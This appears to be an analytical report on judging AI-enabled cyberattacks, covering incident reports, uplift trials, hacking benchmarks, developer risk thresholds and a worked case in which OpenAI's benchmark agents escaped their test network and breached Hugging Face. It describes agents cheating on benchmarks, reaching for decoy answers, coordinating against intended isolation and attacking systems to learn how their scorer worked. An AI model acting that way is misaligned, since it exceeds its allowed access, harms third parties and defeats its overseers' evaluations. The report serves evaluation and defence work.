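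The website case has the best example of an agent abandoning a dead end. In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made its server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff", meaning that it was beyond an amateur who runs other people's tools. He picked this example because it impressed him, so it shows what the agents could sometimes do, but not how they got into the other sites.

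Trial and error on its own is weaker evidence. The attacker in the cloud case took over an account with "admin" in its name, found it had no special privileges, and then tried others until one worked. A script can go through a list of names in the same way. The attacker also tried to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, which look like numbers a model made up. Brucato and Clark reasonably treat these numbers as evidence of AI, but they are also evidence that whoever or whatever chose the targets didn't check them.

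An attacker who gives up on hard targets may have reached the limit of their ability, but a skilled attacker with thousands of easy targets also has good reason to skip the hard ones. The evidence for a limit is stronger in the firewall case because the attacker tried and failed before giving up. The attacker's own notes record patched services, closed ports, and flaws that didn't apply to the victim's software. According to AWS, the AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and couldn't debug an exploit that failed.

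That limit applied to a person who asked an AI for advice and carried out much of it. It may not apply to an agent that reads its own error messages, and Clark's ransomware agent did the sort of debugging that the firewall attacker could not. An analyst should therefore not use the AWS case to measure what AI-run attacks can achieve.

### What happens when reports omit the failures

Unit 42 investigated another attacker whose failures are unusually well documented, because an agent accidentally exposed the attacker's whole working directory online. This Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model through an agent program called Hermes and tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

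That makes 14 confirmed successes, or about 3%. But all 14 came from the manual part of the campaign. In the one autonomous session that Unit 42 recovered, from 7 May 2026, the agent did not break into any systems. If Unit 42 had published only the successes, it could have truthfully written that a hacker with an autonomous agent had broken into 14 systems, and most readers would have credited the agent.

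The agent showed some judgement. It found 84 installations of one program, discovered that the settings on a vulnerable one blocked the exploit, and estimated that it could exploit "probably 0" of them. It then compared ten families of products and switched to a more widely used one. It noticed that the public exploit for that product needed a form open to anyone, while the forms it had found required a login. An agent can therefore show signs of skill without having any victims.

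Andy Piazza, Unit 42's director of threat intelligence, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that AI had let the attacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale of their campaigns". That fairly describes how many systems the agent could look through, which Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours, but it isn't true of the number of confirmed victims.

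Unit 42 also argues that the agent only narrowly failed, because it could have exploited targets with weaker settings. The agent found 25,209 possible targets in China but checked the versions of only about 40. Even if those were a random sample and none was exploitable, as many as 7% of the rest could have been, at 95% confidence. Unit 42 may be right, but the sample is too small to tell. Unit 42's overall count is also incomplete, because the attacker had deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets.

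In the firewall case, AWS reports that the attacker compromised more than 600 devices but doesn't say how many the attacker tried, so the figure shows the attack's reach but not how often the method works. Six hundred devices would be a 60% success rate if the attacker had tried 1,000, and 0.06% if the attacker had tried a million. A 60% rate would mean that weak passwords were very common or that the attacker chose targets well, while a 0.06% rate would mean only that a scanner had been running for weeks.

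Reports on a single victim have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A company calls in Unit 42 after an attacker has succeeded, so the investigators may never learn how many other companies the same attacker failed to enter. An intrusion that took ten hours could be the attacker's only attempt or the best of fifty.

Leaving out failures can also make an agent look less capable than it was, because how it recovers from them is some of the best evidence of skill. Unit 42's ransomware report mentions only one setback, when rules on who could change the company's files stopped the attacker from planting backdoors. The report credits the agents with replanning in real time, but doesn't describe what they did after they were blocked. Readers can confirm from the report that the attack was fast, but not that the agents were good at solving problems.

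### Whether scale is itself a capability

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about whether attacking more victims, more cheaply, counts as a new capability.

McKerchar thinks the change matters less than people fear. The same signals reveal human and AI intruders, and it matters "surprisingly little" which kind a defender faces. McKerchar also expects AI to find stealth difficult, because there is no public collection of stealthy techniques to train on and training on code doesn't reward a model for going unnoticed. The published cases give this view some support. About 11 out of 12 websites withstood attack, the firewall attacker failed against patched systems, and an ordinary approval rule stopped the backdoors in Unit 42's case.

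The other side argues that the need for skilled labour used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI removes this limit. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the firewall attacker had worked in ways that would previously have required "substantial resources and technical expertise", according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. Clark argues that an attacker with an agent pays only for computing instead of spending engineering time on a script for each new target, which makes it worthwhile to try every old vulnerability on every neglected system.

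The website figures show how large the difference could be. If an attacker had paid a skilled person $50 an hour for the 23 hours that a typical success took, each success would have cost $1,150, not counting failures. At that cost, a victim worth $500 to a criminal would not have been worth attacking, but the same victim would be worth attacking if each success cost $50. Small organisations that were never worth an expert's time might then become targets, even if attackers used only old techniques.

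Claims about who can now attack have less support than claims about cost. Morin argues that breaking out of a container takes people considerable expertise, and that an operator can now send an agent to do it with "no prior knowledge necessary". But nobody knows what the operator of the 29 May agent knew. Cisco Talos found that some attackers who rely on AI get substandard tools that they can barely update, while AI is "a true force multiplier" for sophisticated ones. If that is typical, AI may widen the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers even as it helps both. The firewall attacker fits this pattern fairly well, having succeeded easily hundreds of times but repeatedly failed at anything harder.

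The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company that already has good passwords, prompt patching and separated networks may only need to respond faster, for example with the automatic systems Unit 42 recommends, which cancel stolen credentials and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. Insurers and governments have to consider all the organisations without those basics, so a fall in the cost of an attack matters a great deal to them.

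Attackers could operate at scale long before AI, but mostly against identical targets. Slammer and Mirai spread quickly because one method worked on every machine they infected. The agents in the website case faced more than 1,200 sites, built differently by different companies, and spent about a day on each one they entered. If they had to find a separate way into many of those sites, the scale depended on skill, and treating the campaign as mere repetition would understate it. If most of the successes came from the same few flaws, the campaign was closer to an expensive scan. Sorting the hundred break-ins by type of flaw would largely show which explanation is right.

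## Measuring what the AI added: tests and trials

Even complete records of an incident can't show how much AI helped the attacker, because nobody saw the same attacker try the same thing without it. The hacker in the OALABS logs breached at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex. We can't tell from the logs whether he would have breached none of them without AI, or whether an ordinary scanner and a few published exploits would have got him into ten, so the AI might account for all 14 breaches or only four.

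Uplift can be measured as the attacker's chance of success with AI minus the chance without it. An investigator sees only the attack that used AI, so incident reports often estimate what would have happened without it, as in Unit 42's comparison with red teams. Researchers can get better evidence by giving AI to some people and not to others, or by testing a model alone on tasks whose difficulty for people is known.

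### Trials with people

The most direct evidence is a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for Britain's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the control group could not. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack.

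Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimated effects of AI on finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference, because a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and three in ten of these novices finished. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 20 percentage points either way, so an 18-point gain could be luck.

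The other results have similar limits. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only those who finished also loses some of the benefit of randomising. If AI helps weaker participants finish who otherwise wouldn't, but they finish slowly, the AI group's average time gets worse even though AI has helped. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, so the trial measured the help available from models with their safeguards on.

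Four weeks later, RAND published a much more alarming result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial were given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

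The two studies are consistent. In the trial, a person asked a chatbot for advice and then had to understand it and carry it out, while in the retest the agent did the work. The retest also used newer models, so nobody can say how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act. Either way, RAND's trial was already out of date as a guide to current risk when it was published.

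The retest had no control group, but the trial provides a rough one. If almost no novice could finish the harder chains and an agent always can, installing the agent raises a novice's success rate by close to 100 percentage points, which is too much for a margin of error to explain. The timings are weaker evidence, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

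Other human studies are less useful for judging attacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on practice challenges. It is a good source on how a beginner works with such a tool, but it doesn't show what the agent added because it had no second student working without one.

The evidence from defence is better. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who manage login rules were 48% more accurate on average with a purpose-built agent and, at equal accuracy, 43% faster. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that AI assistants helped non-experts recognise phishing e-mails and intrusions. AI could therefore help an attacker less against a defender who also has it than a trial against a passive target suggests.

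### Differences, ratios and the choice of control

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, reported that 73.3% of the teams using AI in one competition succeeded, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. These figures count only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| How to express the result | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 73.3 − 46 | 27.3 percentage points |
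| Ratio of success rates | 73.3 ÷ 46 | 1.6 times as likely to succeed |
| Ratio of failure rates | 26.7 ÷ 54 | About half as likely to fail |

All three are correct, and a headline could use any of them. A ratio sounds most dramatic when the starting rate is low. RAND's 18-point gain would be a tenfold increase if it took novices from 2% to 20%, but an increase of less than a third if it took them from 60% to 78%. A difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, because it gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts. Unlike participants in a trial, teams in the competition chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did may have been better or more motivated to begin with.

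The answer also depends on what the control group has. In the invented figures below, a novice completes a task 30% of the time with a new AI agent.

| Control | Success rate of the control | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same novice with a search engine | 12% | +18 points | 2.5 |
| Same novice with last year's chatbot | 25% | +5 points | 1.2 |
| Expert without AI | 80% | −50 points | 0.4 |

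The agent is the same in every row, but someone could truthfully describe it as a large help, a small help or far worse than a professional. Each comparison suits a different decision. A government asking what AI as a whole has done to crime needs the comparison with a search engine. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs the comparison with the best tools people can already get, since withholding a model does little if an equally good one is free. Testing a claim that an agent has replaced skilled attackers requires comparing it with an expert, although strictly that doesn't measure uplift, because it compares different people.

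For an incident, the control should be whatever that attacker would have used without AI. The firewall attacker AWS described would presumably have had a password-guessing script, so the uplift on the break-ins is smaller than it would be if the control were no tools.

A trial can reveal little when the outcome it measures is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of one person. RAND's harder attack chains had the same problem.

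### Tests of the model alone

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence about AI's hacking ability comes from giving a model tasks and counting how many it solves. Such tests measure what a model can do, but not how much it adds to what a particular person can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats uplift and autonomy as separate risks. It measures uplift with short puzzles, because each resembles one skill an attacker needs, and autonomy with 32 more realistic environments. The puzzles measure uplift only loosely, since an agent did them without a human partner. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) also uses a benchmark, with eight attack tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try.

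*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries to connect benchmark scores to harm. It first estimates the risk with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert opinion. It then converts the scores into estimates of how much AI changes each part of an attack. Estimating the baseline first is sensible, but the conversion relies on the judgement of experts, or of language models standing in for them, and most of it has not been tested in trials.

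ExploitGym is one of the most demanding benchmarks, and the one OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (*ExploitGym*, 2026) built it from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has two hours to turn these into a working exploit.

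To prove success, the agent must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the flaw it was given. The researchers added this check because agents often found an easier way in.

| Model | Retrieved the secret | Used the intended flaw | Share of all 898 tasks | Still worked with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
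| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |

The main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, most of the exploits failed. This is good evidence that established protections still work against AI, though not perfectly.

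The gap between the first two columns of results matters just as much for judging novelty. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 times by a route other than the one it had been given, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the original one. In a few cases it decided that the original was a dead end and searched the program for another flaw. The benchmark was meant to measure exploitation, but these results are also evidence of discovery. Some of the flaws may already have been public, since the test uses old versions of software.

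Simulated networks test a longer sequence of steps. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each generation did better than the one before. Giving a model ten times as many tokens improved its results by up to 59%, and this required no extra skill from the person running the test. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

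### Why 10–20% and 78% can both be right

In July 2026 a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center reassured readers that the strongest models solve only "roughly 10–20%" of exploitation tasks, citing ExploitGym and a related benchmark. OpenAI later reported that, over many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which means the other 700 (78%) had each been solved at least once.

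The SANS figure fairly summarizes the published scores. Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. *CyberGym* (Wang et al.) reports a success rate of about 20% for the best combinations of model and software on a related benchmark, where an agent reproduces a flaw from a description, which is easier than writing an exploit. But these rates are for one model making one attempt at each task under fixed limits, while OpenAI counted a task as solved if any model had ever solved it.

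Repeated attempts can greatly increase an agent's chance of solving a task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 17.5%, eight attempts give about a 78% chance, which happens to match OpenAI's figure.

The match is a coincidence, because real attempts aren't independent. Several models solve the same easy tasks, and no model solves some of the others. If the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested had succeeded independently, they would together have solved about 320 tasks. They solved 239, even counting some six-hour runs. Running the same models more times would therefore probably not have reached 700.

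Newer models and more computing effort are likely to explain much of the rest. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model, among others, and let some of them reason far longer than its public products allow. Model improvements can matter within a few months. OpenAI's score on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Different scoring rules could also explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues accept only exploits of the intended flaw and OpenAI's "correct answer" may be a looser standard.

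Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be impossible. A flaw can crash a program without giving an attacker any way to control it, and the benchmark has no known solution for many of its tasks. If all 198 were impossible, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 22% of the remaining 700 tasks, rather than 17.5% of the total. Its true success rate on solvable tasks is probably between the two, since a newer model, or one run with more effort, may solve a few more.

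Which success rate to use depends on whether the attacker can retry undetected. An attacker with a copy of the victim's software can try a hundred times in private and use only the version that works, so the rate over many attempts is the better guide. If every attempt must run against the victim's system, each failure risks setting off an alarm, and the rate for a single attempt matters more.

### Where test scores go wrong

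A model may score well on a test because it saw the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a newer model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. This result, unlike the perfect score, shows that Astra's ability was not just memory.

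Contamination matters less for judging some attacks than for judging the model's ability. A victim with an unpatched server suffers the same harm whether the agent reproduces an exploit from its training data or works it out. The difference matters for flaws discovered after the model was trained, because its training data can't include exploits for them.

Cheating is harder to deal with, because an agent that steals the answer gets the same score as one that solves the problem. OpenAI tested for this by placing decoys around ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Wang and colleagues rely on their AI judges to catch such shortcuts. Human experts checked 58 cases and agreed with one judge in all of them and with the other, based on Claude, in 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude-based judge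 credited an agent with the intended exploit when the agent had used something else. That judge was the only one used for the Mythos Preview results, so the figure of 157 may be a little high.

Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it often stopped early after labeling a flaw useless. It used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each task. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. In a separate six-hour test, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark. A low score can therefore mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to get a better one, and a criminal with money and patience might get better results.

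The targets are also usually too easy, which makes tests overstate what the AI can do. In most benchmarks, nobody notices the failed logins, changes the passwords or disconnects the server while the agent works. RAND's researchers think tests now need human defenders, even though they are expensive and the results would depend on their skill. Until such tests are common, a perfect score on a simulated network is weak evidence that the AI could breach a company with a competent security team.

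### Which stage becomes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to decide which test scores matter. They selected seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and divided each pattern into stages. To find the bottlenecks, the stages that stop most attackers, they ask how much time, labour and knowledge each stage used to take and how hard it was to repeat on many targets.

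AI matters most where it speeds up a bottleneck. Imagine an attack that takes a skilled person 100 hours: 60 to find a flaw, 30 to write an exploit and 10 to search the network afterwards. An AI that does all the searching saves 10 hours, while one that finds flaws ten times as fast saves 54. The first AI may produce a more impressive log, with thousands of commands in a few minutes, but it changes the attack much less.

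The researchers compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, with a basket of typical attacks instead of groceries. Developers can price the same basket for each new model to see where costs are falling. ExploitGym provides one such price: GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, or about $260 per working exploit once failures are included. Nobody has paid human experts to attempt the same 898 tasks, so the size of the saving is unknown. Some stages also have no earlier price to compare. If a novice could never have written the exploit at any cost, AI has made the work possible for that person rather than cheaper.

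The paper's test results are now old. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 new challenges, but none of the 12 hardest, and succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that AI gave attackers more speed and scale but could not run a serious attack by itself. The conclusion about autonomy was outdated within 18 months. The paper's method has held up better, as has its warning that testers focus too much on exploits and too little on how well AI helps attackers hide and stay inside a network.

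### What counts as dangerous to the developers

AI companies set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

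Critical is much more demanding. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model must be able to develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. In its tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

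Anthropic has no equivalent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one for automated research. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls it odd that cyber ability drove more of the changes in that report than anything else, yet had no chapter or rating. Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking models, including Mythos Preview, but the policy doesn't specify what level of hacking ability would require that.

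Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats hacking as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation. Under its September 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. In April 2026 the company added another kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but criticises the company for still relying mainly on its own judgement.

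| Threshold | Could a model reach it by automating known methods? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes, if it removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not with known flaws and familiar strategies alone |
| Google DeepMind, critical level for cyber | Yes, if the added harm is severe enough |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | There is no cyber threshold to reach |

The boundary of OpenAI's Critical level depends on novelty, and so on how specifically an attack is described. A zero-day in a familiar class of flaw counts towards the level, so a model could qualify without inventing a new kind of attack. It is less clear whether an unusual combination of familiar steps, like the one at RubyGems, would count as a novel strategy.

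Finding that an attack used only commodity techniques therefore doesn't show that the model behind it is safe to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" among the ways AI could enable large cyberattacks, and AI can lower those barriers using old methods. The finding does mean that the attack isn't evidence that the model has reached the Critical level. A reporter who reads that a model carried out a complete ransomware attack should ask which threshold the attack bears on before calling it a new class of danger.

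### Using test results to read an incident

Test results are most useful for judging whether an agent could have done a particular step without help. For example, RAND's agents completed whole attack chains from prompts that contained no expertise, which makes it more believable that the agent in the OALABS case supplied most of the method. RAND's retest can't show that the agent worked unaided against any one of the 14 companies, but that claim no longer assumes the model had unusual abilities.

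Test results can also cast doubt on a claim. Suppose a model completes a type of step in one test out of 100, and a report says that an agent did it in a real attack. The agent may have tried about 100 times, or had a better set-up than the testers gave it. Otherwise a person probably helped. Each possibility leaves different traces, so the investigator can use the score to decide what to look for in the logs.

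This reasoning works only if the test resembles the incident. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safeguards switched off. When they restored OpenAI's standard filters and used their ordinary prompts, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, usually before the agent had used any tools. The score of 120 is therefore a reasonable guide to what the model can do, but not to what a paying customer can get from it. RAND's trial has the opposite bias, because refusals slowed its participants. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware may face no filters.

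The difference can be just as large when nobody asks the model to attack anything. OpenAI repeated some ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, and the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. An incident that begins in a laboratory can reveal an ability the public version also has, without showing how often it would use that ability.

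The software around the model also affects how much help an attacker gets. The firewall attacker was acting on an AI's advice, so a score for an agent would have overestimated the help available. A score for a chatbot would have underestimated Clark's ransomware agent. An analyst who knows only that an attacker "used Claude" or "used GPT" can't tell which score applies. The analyst needs provider logs or recovered sessions to establish the model's exact version, its tools, its safeguards and the number of attempts.

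## A worked case: the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented attack by AI agents so far. Five parties have published accounts of it: Hugging Face, the company that ran the agents, the maker of the software the agents escaped through, and two groups of outside researchers. The accounts overlap enough for an analyst to check them against each other.

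OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, on a network with no direct route to the internet. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran itself. On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Two days later, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Early on 11 July, an agent extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands there.

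According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents started from one worker, a program that processes users' datasets, and gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

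### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Few victims get such a detailed record. The agents had taken over a code-testing service that somebody else had left open on the internet, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from this base while stopping the attack. It matched these with its own logs and used open-weight AI models to decipher most of the encrypted material. Hugging Face wrote that it had tried commercial models first, but that their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code.

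noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the test network and setting up a base |
| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through the clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

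More than a quarter of the 17,600 actions came before 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems, so the total includes actions that were not against Hugging Face. It also leaves out actions the company could not recover.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. It suggested that they used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither was right, because the attack came from a developer's own test. The true explanation was not on the list, so Heuer's method would have failed here for the same reason as at Binance.

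OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity on its own network. The next day the team found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

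The strongest of these three matches is the name of an internal OpenAI server, which was unlikely to appear in Hugging Face's investigation unless something on OpenAI's network was involved. The other two are weaker, because two unrelated intruders can hold the same leaked credentials and could conceivably use the same hijacked account. All three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

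### What the outside researchers could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised inside the package server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

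The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this narrower period. The review did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training or their later break-in on OpenAI's own network.

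The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of how the agents reasoned and cooperated, but not of whether the flaws were new.

They also warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This bias would be especially harmful when judging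 novelty, because it could make fast use of known methods look like new capability.

Some of the researchers' figures are more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 is close to the number of transcripts that a simple text search for the message board found, and the researchers checked their coverage by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. The figure of 700 probably depends more on the AI's judgement, because it requires deciding what each agent was doing. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts, although the alterations the researchers found were small.

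Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Both companies had earlier described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Many of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

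### Grading the steps

The verdicts of OpenAI, McKerchar, the SANS writer and Willison seem to conflict. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) also called the incident "unprecedented" and the capabilities state of the art. Willison found the attack very sophisticated but also called it a "classic attack pattern". Grading the main steps separately makes it easier to see what each verdict is based on.

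| Step | Date in July | Grade | Verdicts it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping through flaws in the package server | 8–9 | New instances of known classes | OpenAI on the flaws, McKerchar on the methods |
| Using publicly exposed credentials | 10–11 | Plain reuse | SANS and McKerchar |
| Exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's data processing | 11 | New instances of known classes | OpenAI on the flaws, McKerchar on the methods, Willison on sophistication |
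| Moving through cloud systems with stolen credentials | 11–13 | Mostly plain reuse | SANS, McKerchar and Willison's "classic" pattern |
| Gaining control of a machine on OpenAI's own network | 19 | Adapted public exploit | SANS and McKerchar |

There is good evidence that the flaws in the package server were unknown. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models found zero-days in its product. However, these are old classes of flaw. The agents got out by making the server fetch things for them, the same general method that agents had used at RubyGems in May. On 13 July, agents used another flaw, in how the package server unpacked data from software packages. JFrog's advisories include a flaw of that class in the same product from 2022.

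Those advisories also give some idea of how hard the flaws were to find. JFrog published 43 between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. The list doesn't identify who found each flaw, and JFrog or others may have started searching harder after the incident. But the software still had many flaws left to find, so finding one is only modest evidence of skill.

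The agents also had practice on this server. OpenAI says that agents began trying to get online through it in May, during training, and succeeded on 26 May. The model that led the July attack had trained during the weeks when this was possible, and training rewarded some of its attempts to probe its surroundings. After OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, agents needed a new way out and found one within two days. They used a new flaw, but agents had already looked for a way out through this server before the rebuild.

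The flaws at Hugging Face are harder to check, because they were in one company's own system and no public list covers them. One let the agents read files they should not have been able to see, and the other was the template injection. OpenAI describes both as zero-days, and neither company has mentioned an earlier report of either flaw. In its first statement, OpenAI said the incident showed that models can find new attack paths "without source-code access". That description fits the first flaw better than the second. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents got the worker's source code through the first flaw, so they may already have had the code when they found the second.

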